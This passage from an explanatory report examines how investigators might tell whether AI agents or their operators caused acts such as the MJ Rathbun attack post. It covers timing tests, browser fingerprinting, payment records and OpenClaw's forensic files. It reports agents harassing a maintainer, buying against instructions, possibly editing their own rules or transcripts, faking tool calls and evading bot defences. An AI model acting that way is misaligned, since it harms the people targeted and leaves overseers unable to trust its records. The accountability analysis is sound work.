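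Neither content nor ownership agreed with the timing. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.04 for both, and neither result was statistically significant. Li had said in the first version of the paper that timing agreed with both.

Li now argues that the signals reflect different kinds of human involvement. This is possible, since an operator could order advertisements on a regular schedule. But it means that content and profiles don't support the idea that irregular posting is human, and Li accepts that the main support must come from an outage.

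After security researchers found Moltbook's database open to anyone, the site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

This test has serious problems. The 36.9% does not match the paper's overall figure of 54.8% and is probably left over from the first version. The paper also contradicts itself about who returned first, claiming elsewhere that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual reconnection.

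The dates are also inconsistent. Li writes that the site went down on the afternoon of 31 January and came back early in the afternoon of 3 February, nearly 68 hours later. Elsewhere Li dates the start to 1 February, which would fit a 44-hour outage. Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when the site would have been offline under either start date.

The outage itself could have created the irregularity it was supposed to explain. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, even if nobody prompted it. Li describes removing only gaps of less than a second. If the long gap stayed in, agents that posted regularly before the outage and resumed right after it could look human-influenced because of that gap alone.

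Even a sound result would mainly have shown which operators were paying attention, because an operator can reconnect an agent without telling it what to post. Li acknowledges producing the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that it may still contain errors.

### The 54% figure

In this paper, 54.8% of the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times had a coefficient above 1.0. Those 5,387 accounts were just under 10% of all the accounts in the data, and most of the rest had posted too little for anyone to classify them. People often cite the paper for the claim that 54% of activity on Moltbook was human, but it does not show that.

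The figure is a share of accounts, not posts. The median human-influenced account made 5 posts a day, compared with 11.3 for the median autonomous one. The label applies to a whole account, so a person may not have written or requested every post on a human-influenced account.

The shares also changed considerably between two versions of Li's paper dated five days apart. In the first, which Li dated 7 February, 27% of accounts followed the heartbeat pattern, 37% looked human and 37% were ambiguous, according to Euronews (2026). In the revision of 12 February, the autonomous share was 15.3% and the human-influenced share was 54.8%. Li attributes the change to leaving out comments and extending the period from ten days to fourteen.

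The length of the period matters because a longer one gives an agent more time to be interrupted. When Li recalculated the coefficients over much shorter periods, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% just after it.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared posts by 10,659 Moltbook agents with their operators' posts on X, and checked whether the operators were writing the agents' posts themselves. The share of agents flagged as possibly human-controlled depended on the filter. One that combined several timing features flagged 8.8%, while one based only on how much the gaps between posts varied flagged 20.1%.

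Those percentages are not directly comparable with the 54.8%, because these agents averaged only about four posts each and many probably posted too little to be flagged. But both filters ran on the same agents, and one flagged more than twice as many as the other. The same study found strong signs of automation across the platform, with posts at all hours and many gaps of around 30 minutes between posts.

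### Fast, automated and irregular

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives the best reason to doubt that irregular timing means a human. It examined the 100 most active accounts that were still active at the end of its 40 days of Moltbook data, and classified 99 of them as irregular.

Those accounts also acted far too fast for people. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and often under one. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts had some of the most irregular timing on the site, so irregular timing is not reliable evidence that a person was at work.

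Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the actions came at random, as they might if each agent decided separately whether to answer each new post. Random actions of this kind form a *Poisson process*, in which the gaps between actions have a coefficient of variation of 1. The real gaps did not fit this pattern. Of 545,833 gaps, 142,573 lasted less than a second, and much longer pauses separated the bursts of activity. This looks like a program working through a batch of tasks.

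A program that posts in such bursts can be completely regular and still get a high coefficient. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and leaves ten comments, one second apart. It has nine gaps of one second and then one of almost half an hour, repeated all day, which gives a coefficient of about 3.

Differences in method explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
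|---|---|---|
| Period | 14 days, to 10 February | 40 days, to 9 March |
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | The 100 most active that were still active at the end |
| What they timed | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Coefficient that counts as irregular | Above 1.0 | 0.7 or more |
| Irregular accounts | 54.8% | 99% |

Comments probably matter most, because an agent can leave dozens in one visit. The choice of accounts also matters, since picking the busiest tends to select those that work in bursts. The lower threshold matters less, because Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the 99 accounts as well above it.

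The measurements are therefore compatible, but they undermine the inference that irregular posting times indicate a human. They do not prove that nobody was directing the 100 accounts. A person can start a script that then posts thousands of times, and Li describes what looks like a case of this. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and when several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person was running all four with scripts.

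Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the heartbeat interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li studied. An agent that followed both versions exactly, with ten gaps of four hours and then eighty of half an hour, would have a coefficient of about 1.2 and count as human-influenced.

### When regularity is decisive

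In *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of what agents write about themselves, Lewis (2026) accepts that the heartbeat leaves a useful trace across a large population, but she gives regular and irregular posting different weight: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." No person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. An agent, however, can depart from its schedule for many reasons. Someone may mention it, another program may wake it, or the site may make it wait and try again. Its operator's laptop may shut down, or the operator may run out of paid model use. It may also wake on time and decide not to post.

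Some of these have a large effect. An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule but posts at only half of its wake-ups, chosen at random, has a coefficient of about 0.7, which is in the ambiguous range. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to stay below 0.5. An agent that posts every hour from 8 in the morning to 11 at night, because its operator closes the laptop overnight, has a coefficient of about 1.3. It would count as human-influenced even though its operator did nothing else.

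Lewis is right about irregularity, which weakens Li's best-known conclusion, that Moltbook's viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Three of the six stories, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, began with accounts that posted at irregular times. Li also points out that these topics became less common after the outage, when operators had to reconnect.

But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instruction file had suggested, also declined, from 17.2% of posts to 4.4%. That was a steeper fall than for consciousness or the religion, so a topic's decline does not show that people were responsible for it. People may well have staged some of the stories, since the open database let outsiders post as any agent, but posting times are weak evidence that they did.

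Regular timing is better evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Posts on the half-hour for a week show that software was publishing them, but not who chose the subject. An operator can write the text of a scheduled job, and Li concedes that someone could imitate a heartbeat by sending prompts at even intervals. Lewis also describes a much stricter standard than a low coefficient over five posts.

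Lewis uses posting speed to judge whether a person was controlling an individual agent. An agent called eudaemon_0 made 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between its comments were under a second. Two of the comments, 704 and 763 characters long, appeared less than a millisecond apart. She concludes that such patterns rule out human puppeteering. They do rule out a person typing comments into the site one at a time, and one person could hardly have written that much in eleven days, but an operator could still have told the agent what to argue.

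*Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026) applies the idea behind the timing test to people and programs that launch cryptocurrencies, but it describes regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior". This more careful wording leaves open who was giving the orders.

### Applying the test to one agent

MJ Rathbun's posting times are harder to interpret than those of most Moltbook agents because much of the agent's GitHub activity responded to other people. A single coefficient for the whole record would therefore mix their habits with its own.

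An investigator could reduce this problem by separating what the agent started, such as new pull requests and blog posts, from its replies. Li left out comments for the same reason. Pull requests opened at even intervals through the night would strengthen the case that scheduled jobs were driving the work. Shambaugh published his data, so others can try this.

The agent wrote that it checked its open pull requests every 30 minutes. If so, its replies should tend to follow those checks, at roughly the same two points in each hour, no matter when the other person had commented. A reply at another time may have been prompted by a message from the operator, but a GitHub notification or an earlier task that overran could also explain the timing.

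The attack post would be difficult to place on such a timetable. The relevant time is when the agent began, since it had to search Shambaugh's history and write the post before publishing it, but the public record shows only when the post appeared.

A more basic limit is that the coefficient describes a long series of actions, while the dispute is about one of them. An agent that acts exactly every 30 minutes for 59 hours has a coefficient of 0. If its operator then orders one extra post, halfway between two scheduled actions, the coefficient rises to about 0.06, and the test still classifies the account as autonomous.

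## What websites and payment records can identify

Anyone can look up an account's posting times, but a website's private logs hold much more about each visit. They could show whether a program was using an account, even if the account belonged to the operator. Payment records can add the cardholder's name. Outsiders rarely see either kind of record, which is why much of the evidence on what such logs can reveal comes from test websites that researchers built.

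### What a visitor reveals

Before a page appears, the website receives the visitor's *IP address*, which identifies an internet connection and often shows whether it belongs to a home or a data centre. To set up encryption using a protocol called TLS, the browser also sends the site a list of the encryption methods it supports. Programs differ in what they list, so this first message gives a clue to the software in use.

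Each request also has *headers*, short lines of text with details such as the browser's name and the visitor's preferred language. A program can put false information there, so a contradiction between two headers is often more informative than either one alone. Once the page loads, a script on it can read the screen size and installed fonts, and log keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements. A *fingerprint* is a set of such features that a website can use to recognise a type of client, such as a particular browser or agent.

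For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students use a test site to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The students' mouse pointers travelled across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Several agents pasted their text, and Manus, which typed, averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

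### Six agents and five page tasks

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested whether a website could tell which agent was visiting it. They built a site that logged connection settings, headers, timing and behaviour on the page. Every agent and human participant got the same seven pages and one attempt at each. The pages contained five tasks:

- Enter an email address and press a button. This task had three versions, two of which looked identical although only one had a working button.
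- Scroll down a panel and press a button to reveal a counterargument.
- Press a button that appears only while the mouse pointer is over a panel.
- Answer a quiz question whose buttons have hidden labels that do not match the visible answers.
- Press a button and wait 1.5 to 3 seconds for a confirmation.

Three of the six agents were the open-source systems AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running the same OpenAI model. The others were the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, each running its own company's model. Each agent made 30 visits. For comparison, 30 people did the tasks, and three conventional crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages, made 30 visits each.

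Headers alone distinguished some agents. Two headers indicated different browsers in 93% of AutoGen's requests, and 89% of Browser Use's requests had combinations of headers that a real browser would not produce. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical connection settings and headers, so the researchers needed timing or behaviour to tell them apart. Skyvern was also identifiable by its behaviour, because it filled in forms without pressing any keys. Only AutoGen and Browser Use pressed the button that depended on the pointer's position.

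The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to assign each visit to a type of visitor. It combined 200 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. They tested it only on visits left out of the training data.

| Features used | Accuracy | Types of visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | Agents, people and crawlers |
| Connection settings | 76.7% | Agents, people and crawlers |
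| Headers | 82.0% | Agents, people and crawlers |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | Agents and people |
| All four combined | 100% | Agents and people |

Behavioural features produced the perfect score without the other three kinds of feature. The score covers only the six agents and the people, because the crawlers did not run the page's scripts and so left no behaviour to measure.

The test was easier than real life in at least two ways. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last task in all 30 of their visits, which may have helped the classifier identify them because its data included the pages each visitor opened. The 30 people all used the researchers' laptop, so the network features may partly have identified the laptop rather than the people. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to identify a particular machine or connection, connection settings became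 noticeably worse at picking out people, but behaviour still identified every visit correctly.

A website that wants to respond to an agent must classify the visit before it ends. Kang and colleagues therefore measured how well the classifier did after only a few requests, using the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of visits given a label that actually belong to it, and *recall* is the share of visits belonging to a label that are given it. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum.

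Suppose Skyvern makes 40 visits, and the classifier labels 50 visits as Skyvern's, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 30/50, or 0.6, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75, which gives an F1 of about 0.67.

After three requests, the average F1 across visitor types was above 60%. That score is high enough to help decide whether to show a visitor an extra check, but far too low for accusing anyone.

OpenClaw was not among the six agents, and the researchers controlled both the website and the instructions. The method also identifies the type of agent but not its operator, so two people running the same agent with the same model could leave the same fingerprint even if they gave it different instructions.

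The study's best evidence, mouse movements and scrolling, would probably be missing in the matplotlib case. MJ Rathbun's log lists commands for GitHub's command-line program, which involves neither. A person entering those commands would send GitHub much the same requests.

### OpenClaw in an ordinary browser

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the weeks around the matplotlib quarrel. They ran it on two Linux laptops, where it controlled the installed Chrome browser, and also visited websites by hand from the same machines. This setup is close to that of an operator whose agent uses their own computer and accounts.

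OpenClaw's browser connections matched patterns that Chrome also produced when a person was using it, so the connection settings did not identify the agent. In one visit, the agent fetched the page with a Python script instead, and the connection matched a pattern from cURL, a common command-line download tool. The same agent can therefore leave different fingerprints depending on how it fetches a page.

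Features that a script reads inside the browser worked much better. One was the state of the browser's permissions, such as whether a site may use the camera. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on visits by humans and by tools that ran a browser, leaving out simple download programs such as cURL. The classifier was right 45.4% of the time using only connection settings, 93.1% using only browser features, and 99.3% using all features combined.

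The comparison included only 40 human visits. Some features may also have reflected the equipment used. The most distinctive screen size was 2560 by 1440 pixels for the human visits and 1920 by 1080 for OpenClaw's, perhaps only because the monitors differed. Fayolle and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

OpenClaw kept the same cookie, a small identifying file, from one visit to the next. A website could use it to link an agent's visits, even without knowing who the operator is. But a site that recognises an agent can't necessarily keep it out, since OpenClaw got past all the site defences in the study.

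Two companies that sell bot detection have looked for OpenClaw in real traffic. HUMAN Security's *OpenClaw in the wild* (2026) describes requests from the IP addresses of OpenClaw gateways exposed to the public internet. The company was confident that OpenClaw's browser automation produced most of this traffic, but said it could not always tell an agent's activity from a person's direct use.

In *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet*, DataDome matched exposed OpenClaw servers against visits to its customers' websites and concluded that outsiders had hijacked many of these servers to copy prices, break into accounts and attempt payment fraud. The paper does not explain how DataDome distinguished a hijacked server from one whose operator was doing these things deliberately.

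Both searches relied on exposed installations, so they would miss a well-secured agent on a home computer. An IP address may lead to a hosting company and from there to the customer who rents the server, but if someone hijacked the agent, that customer may have had nothing to do with the order.

### How long a fingerprint lasts

Fingerprints go out of date quickly. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months, and Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser features vary during their study. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to need regular updates, but they did not test it on later versions of the agents.

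A classifier can become less accurate on a new task even if the software stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. With behavioural data alone, its F1 score fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task was left out of training. Adding browser features raised it above 0.93.

The wording of an agent's instructions also affects identification. In a shopping test in *Known By Their Actions* (2026), the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.917 to 0.443 when the agents received prompts in a standardised form. Random delays between actions also reduced its performance. In both cases, retraining the classifier on the new conditions recovered most or all of the loss.

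A company that constantly collects fresh examples can therefore keep up fairly well. Examining a log from February is harder, because it should be compared with examples from the same versions of the agent, browser and model. Old versions of open-source software are often still available, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

### One shirt, three records

Payment records are better at identifying a person, because a purchase has to be charged to someone's card, but a receipt does not show whether that person wanted the purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives a hypothetical example in which a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway.

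Suppose the customer disputes the charge. Three companies look up the same event, each under its own label.

| Company | Its label | What its record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Task 4471 | The customer told the agent not to buy |
| Retailer | Order 90215 | The order came through the customer's account |
| Payment service | Charge 338 | The customer's card paid for the shirt |

All three records can be accurate. The retailer may know which company provides the agent but not which agent placed the order, and the payment service may identify the customer differently. An investigator could probably match the records by time and amount to establish which task led to which charge. Even then, the retailer would have had good reason to accept the order.

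Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a person approve an application without giving it their password. The application receives an *access token*, which it presents to the website. Suppose a customer approved purchases weeks ago and now tells their agent not to buy a shirt. If the agent orders it anyway, the token may still be valid, in which case the retailer accepts it and sends the shirt. The retailer doesn't receive the customer's instruction, which stays with the agent provider.

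Luitel proposes sending proof of the instruction along with the order. Before starting, the provider would turn the request into precise limits, such as a 15-minute search with no purchase, and ask the customer to approve them. It would then digitally sign a record linking the customer's account, the agent, the task and the limits, so that other companies could check who issued the record and whether anyone had changed it.

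Every request would carry a reference number for the task, which would appear in all three companies' records. At checkout, the retailer would compare the order with the signed limits and refuse it. Each company would keep its records in a form that shows any later changes, and the customer would receive a plain summary of what the agent had tried to do.

This would settle the shirt dispute if the customer read the limits before approving them. It would help less when the request was vague. Bird's question about moving up the gym's waiting list involved no payment, and a list of limits would have protected the stranger only if it had covered other members' bookings.

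Disputes are harder to settle with OpenClaw because the operator takes the place of the agent provider. The original instruction is in a transcript on the operator's own machine, and an operator who disputes a charge could edit that transcript. A signed copy sent to the retailer before the purchase would be better evidence, since the operator could not change it afterwards.

### Declared agents and responsible operators

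Several schemes in 2026 would provide parts of this evidence. In the simplest, an agent identifies itself. Web Bot Auth, which Wang and colleagues describe as an emerging mechanism, lets an agent cryptographically sign part of its requests to a website. A signature is much harder to fake than a browser name in a header. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent's requests already included signature headers.

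The scheme is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues report that Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern do not take part. There is also a reason not to join. When the researchers turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, Manus was the only one of the seven agents that could not complete the tasks. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it had identified itself.

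Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the limits a customer approved and what each party to a purchase was shown. According to Luitel, AP2 does not specify who bears the loss in a dispute or how long companies must keep the evidence.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents authorized to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop technical standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. It would not expressly require records that connect the agent provider, the retailer and the payment service.

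NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity in February and was reviewing comments on it in August. Its first effort would cover agents working inside organizations but not those from untrusted outside sources, such as the kind that appeared at matplotlib and Wikipedia. NIST has said it could address public-facing and individual agents later.

After the attack on him, Shambaugh called for broader rules to identify AI agents, trace their ownership and make operators liable, with platforms required to enforce them. He pointed out that safety measures by the big AI companies would not help with open-source models running on people's own computers. Any scheme that depends on the agent's cooperation has the same weakness, because an operator who controls the software can remove a signature or a label.

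Platforms have more leverage, since even a self-hosted agent needs an account to post on GitHub. GitHub could require a verified operator for every account run by an agent. But an operator could register the agent's account as an ordinary person's, and catching that reliably might mean checking everyone's identity. People with good reasons to write anonymously would then lose protection. A platform could reduce the harm by releasing names only under a court order, but it would still have to store them safely.

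Payment schemes raise a similar privacy problem. Luitel warns that even a random task number can link a person's activity across several companies, so he would make it short-lived and visible only to those involved in the task. The companies would still need to keep their records of the number long enough for a customer to notice a charge and dispute it.

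## What the files on the operator's machine can show

The session transcripts and other files on an operator's machine are usually the best evidence of what the operator told an agent to do. Gruber and Hilgert believe their study of these files is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

### How the researchers found the traces

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. That version came out about a week before the matplotlib quarrel, so its files probably resemble those on the machine that ran MJ Rathbun.

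The researchers read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data, then used the software one step at a time. They installed it, set it up, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents. After each step, they saved a complete copy of the virtual disk and compared it with the previous one. A script listed every file that was new, missing or renamed, or whose contents or timestamps had changed.

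The researchers filtered out changes unrelated to the step, such as those Linux makes in the background. They then opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed. After a voice message, for example, a new file appears in a folder for incoming media, and the transcript includes its location.

This method is good at establishing where OpenClaw keeps its records and what they mean. It is less useful for investigating disputed acts, because the researchers always knew what they had told the agent to do.

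### The main traces

Almost everything is in a hidden folder named .openclaw in the operator's home directory.

| Trace | What it contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls and their results, and any reasoning text from the model provider | What did the agent do, and what led to it? |
| Cron job records | The text and timetable of each job, and the time and outcome of each run | Did the agent act without a fresh request? |
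| Configuration backups | Earlier versions of the settings | What could the agent do at the time? |
| Memory and workspace files | Daily logs, MEMORY.md, USER.md and SOUL.md | What did the agent know, and what rules did it have? |
| Runtime logs | Technical events, such as the start and end of a tool call | Do the other records agree? |

Session transcripts are the richest source. Each line is an entry with its own ID and the ID of the entry it follows, so an investigator can put the conversation in order. When the agent calls a tool, one entry records the tool's name and the request details, and a later entry records the result under the same call ID. For commands, the result may include how long the command took and whether it succeeded. A transcript can show that an agent tried to publish a post and that the attempt worked.

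The transcript also records each switch to another model during a session. MJ Rathbun's operator used several models, so these entries could show which one wrote the attack.

OpenClaw keeps the definition of each scheduled cron job and a record of its runs. If a run sent an email at 3 a.m. and nobody had written to the agent since the previous evening, no new request prompted the email. The operator may still have asked for the job weeks earlier, so an investigator also needs to find out who created it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a heartbeat is a turn in the main session and creates no background task record, so an investigator needs to look for it in the main transcript.

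If an agent's settings have changed since the incident, configuration backups can help show what they were at the time. For example, if the backups date from 3, 9 and 14 February and the agent acted on 11 February, the 9 February copy is the best guide to its model, channels and permissions when it acted.

Memory files contain the agent's notes about its operator and its work, but only in their current version. If the agent read or edited one of these files with its tools, the transcript also contains the text at that moment, so an investigator can reconstruct some of the older versions.

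The runtime logs disappear fastest. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours, but only when it starts up or somebody changes the logging settings. A gateway that has run for a week without a restart may therefore still have a week of logs. An operator who restarts a misbehaving agent may delete any that are more than a day old.

Deleted conversations can stay on the disk longer than deleted logs. When someone deletes a session through OpenClaw, the software removes it from the index of sessions but only renames the transcript, adding ".deleted" and the time. Subagents' transcripts also often stay on the disk after the software has removed them from the index, so an investigator should search the folder rather than rely on the index.

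Other AI systems seem to leave less evidence behind. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with earlier studies of AutoGen and of ChatGPT's mobile app. Neither study had recovered the model's reasoning or a structured record of its tool calls, although the AutoGen researchers had not looked for either.

### What later versions keep

The file locations in the study match installations from early 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, as it stood in October, the software stores transcripts in a separate database for each agent, and the older files are leftovers to import or archive. An investigator who looked only for the old files on a recent installation could wrongly conclude that the operator had wiped them.

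OpenClaw now also keeps a longer-lasting log. OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes it as a record of which agent ran, when, which tools it used and how the run ended. The log is on by default, and its records expire after 30 days, according to OpenClaw's configuration guide. It leaves out prompts, messages and the details of tool calls, so it could show that an agent ran a command at a certain minute, but not what the command was or who asked for it.

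The default settings in OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* set a 30-day age limit for inactive sessions, but no age limit for the archived transcripts of deleted or reset sessions. An operator who cleared a conversation months ago may therefore still have a copy.

### Following an act back to its origin

An investigator starts with an action, such as sending an email, and finds the tool call that carried it out, then reads backwards through the transcript. The entries just before the call may include a web page the agent had read, a note from its memory or some reasoning text. An earlier entry records what triggered the agent's run.

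Prompts from a timer also have the "user" label, so an investigator needs other clues to tell who or what wrote a message with that label. Messages from Telegram include a header with the sender's name, handle, account number and the time. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab to its own installations, explains that heartbeats and cron jobs have their own forms of prompt. In a subagent's transcript, a "user" message may come from the main agent. The investigator can then look in the main agent's transcript for the tool call that started the subagent.

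Gruber and Hilgert sort the result into four classes. An agent with access to its operator's email could produce all of them:

- **Directly instructed.** The operator writes "tell Anna I can't come on Friday", and the agent emails Anna.
- **Derived from an ambiguous instruction.** The operator writes "deal with my inbox", and the agent declines an invitation from Anna.
- **Started by the agent.** A heartbeat wakes the agent, nothing in its instructions concerns Anna, and it writes to her anyway.
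- **Indeterminate.** Anna has the email, but the transcript for that hour is missing.

The classes form a spectrum, and Gruber and Hilgert give no rule for where one class ends and the next begins. The middle two are the hardest to separate. Almost any act can seem to follow from an instruction as broad as "be helpful", so two investigators with the same complete transcript could still classify the same act differently.

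The transcript contains more than the operator saw, so it does not by itself establish what the operator knew. With some models, including Google's Gemini, OpenClaw sends the operator only the text that the model marks as its final answer, and the tool calls and reasoning stay in the file. A draft of an insulting post in the transcript would not prove that the operator had read it. To show that, an investigator would need a message in which the agent sent the draft to the operator.

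Anyone with Summer Yue's files could use the same records to test her explanation for her deleted emails. Compaction leaves its own entry in the transcript, so they could check whether she had told the agent to ask first and whether the summary left out that instruction.

### The matplotlib post as a worked example

No session transcripts, cron records or runtime logs from MJ Rathbun's machine have become public, and Shambaugh noted that the only activity logs were on GitHub. The rest of this section therefore assumes access to a complete copy of the machine's disk, which the operator may have erased.

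GitHub's records show when the attack post appeared. An investigator would look in the transcripts around that time for the command that published it, then check earlier entries for the drafting of the post and the searches of Shambaugh's history. If complete transcripts contained no such command, that would support the idea that a person wrote the post by hand or in an ordinary chatbot session.

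If the command was there, the most useful entries would be those between Shambaugh's closing comment and the post. They would help more than any of the public evidence in deciding between Shambaugh's other two explanations, that the agent acted alone or that the operator directed it.

| What the transcript shows before the post | Most likely class |
|---|---|
| The operator asks for a post criticising Shambaugh | Directly instructed |
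| The agent sends the operator a draft, and the operator approves it | Directly instructed, at least as to publication |
| The agent reports the closure, and the operator tells it to respond | Derived from an ambiguous instruction |
| A timer wakes the agent, which finds the closure and writes the post | Derived from an ambiguous instruction or started by the agent, depending on its standing instructions |
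| There are no entries for those hours | Indeterminate |

The third case would fit the operator's usual answer, "you respond", but it would also mean the operator had heard about the closure before the attack.

In the fourth case, the investigator would have to read the cron job or heartbeat checklist. If it told the agent to answer comments and blog about its dealings with maintainers, an angry post would be a bad way of carrying out an instruction. If it only told the agent to check whether any requests had been merged, the post would look much more like the agent's own idea.

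The operator might also have told the agent days before the quarrel to publicly shame anyone who rejected its code because an AI wrote it. Searching only the hours around the post would miss that instruction, so the investigator would need to read back to the first session and check the memory files for the same rule. If OpenClaw had compacted the conversation before the post, the summary would show whether the model was still receiving the instruction.

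The entries' timestamps would also show whether the operator told the agent to "act more professional" when they claim they did. If the operator sent that message before the post, they already knew that the agent was behaving badly. If they sent it afterwards, this part of their statement would be true, though the file could still contain an earlier order.

### Who changed SOUL.md

The operator could not explain two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". If the agent added them with its file tools, the transcript should contain a tool call with the name of the file and the new text. Agents can also change a file by running a command, so an investigator would have to search the commands as well.

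The entries before the change would show what prompted it. The operator might have asked for a line on free speech and misspelled "amendment" in the request. The idea would then have been the operator's, even though the agent made the edit. If the agent had just been reading Moltbook and nobody had mentioned free speech, that would support Shambaugh's suggestion that the agent had gradually rewritten its own character.

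An edit that the operator made in a text editor would not appear in the transcript, because OpenClaw records only changes made through the agent's tools. An investigator could sometimes infer such an edit. For example, if a line was missing from a file when the agent opened it on 8 February but present when the agent opened it again on 10 February, and the agent had not changed the file in between, somebody had probably edited it outside OpenClaw.

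This comparison works only if the agent opened the file on both dates, and it had little reason to. The gateway supplies the text of SOUL.md to the model automatically, so the agent can follow the file for weeks without any entry showing its contents.

Another possible clue is a report that OpenClaw sometimes stores with its list of sessions. The report lists the workspace files that went into the model's instructions and how many characters each contributed. The free-speech line is about 90 characters long, so adding it would have raised the count for SOUL.md by roughly that much. Gruber and Hilgert warn that the report may be missing or may cover only the most recent state, so it may not reveal the increase.

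If both methods failed, an old backup of the virtual machine might contain an earlier version of the file. That would show that the text had changed and roughly when, but not necessarily who changed it.

### Why a complete disk may not settle the matter

Saved reasoning text is incomplete evidence of why an agent did something. OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary, sometimes with an encrypted version of the reasoning that an investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but they also cite research showing that a model's reasoning text often omits the cues that shaped its answer.

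A complaint about discrimination in MJ Rathbun's reasoning would be consistent with the post, but would not prove that the complaint led the agent to write the post. The operator's messages would be better evidence because they would show what the operator asked for, even if the model described its own motives inaccurately.

The February version of OpenClaw also did not keep the exact text the model received, and the files used to build that text may have changed since. According to OpenClaw's documentation, newer versions can export a session with the prompts OpenClaw submitted and the latest full set of standing instructions, if the software captured them. Those instructions may date from after the act under investigation.

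Running the agent again would not fill this gap. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same actions under conditions they had fixed as far as they could, the agent did not always do the same thing. A request for a reminder could lead it to create a cron job or to edit HEARTBEAT.md, depending on what else was in the model's input. They give three reasons:

- The model's choice of words and tools is partly random.
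- The memory and workspace files in its input differ slightly between runs.
- Outside services return different answers at different times.

If somebody rebuilt MJ Rathbun and the rebuilt agent responded to a rejection with an angry post, that would prove that such a post can appear without an order, but not that the original did. A polite response would be less informative, and it would not show that the operator had ordered the original attack.

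A more serious problem is that the operator controls the evidence. The February transcripts are text files, so an operator can open one and delete an embarrassing request. According to the July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, entries in the index of sessions are safe to edit or delete.

Careless tampering may be detectable. If someone deletes an entry from the transcript, the next entry may still contain the deleted entry's ID. The runtime log may also list a tool call that is missing from the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert have released a free program that compares the two files and merges their records into one timeline. But the runtime log may be gone after a day, and an operator who knows about the comparison can edit both files.

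Records outside the operator's control are a better check. GitHub shows when the agent commented, and a messaging service may still have the operator's original messages. A careful forger could make the transcript match GitHub's public data, but would find it much harder to change the messaging service's copy of the messages.

The agent could also alter the evidence. With OpenClaw's current default settings, the agent can run any command on the machine, which would normally include commands that edit its own transcripts. An incomplete file would therefore not prove that the operator had tampered with it.

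By contrast, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI attested that these were unredacted, but agents had faked some tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

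## What happened when researchers ran such agents under observation

In most of the public cases, only the operator can look up what people had told the agent beforehand. To avoid this problem, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran their own OpenClaw agents and kept the logs for *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They did this in February 2026, the same month as the matplotlib quarrel.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

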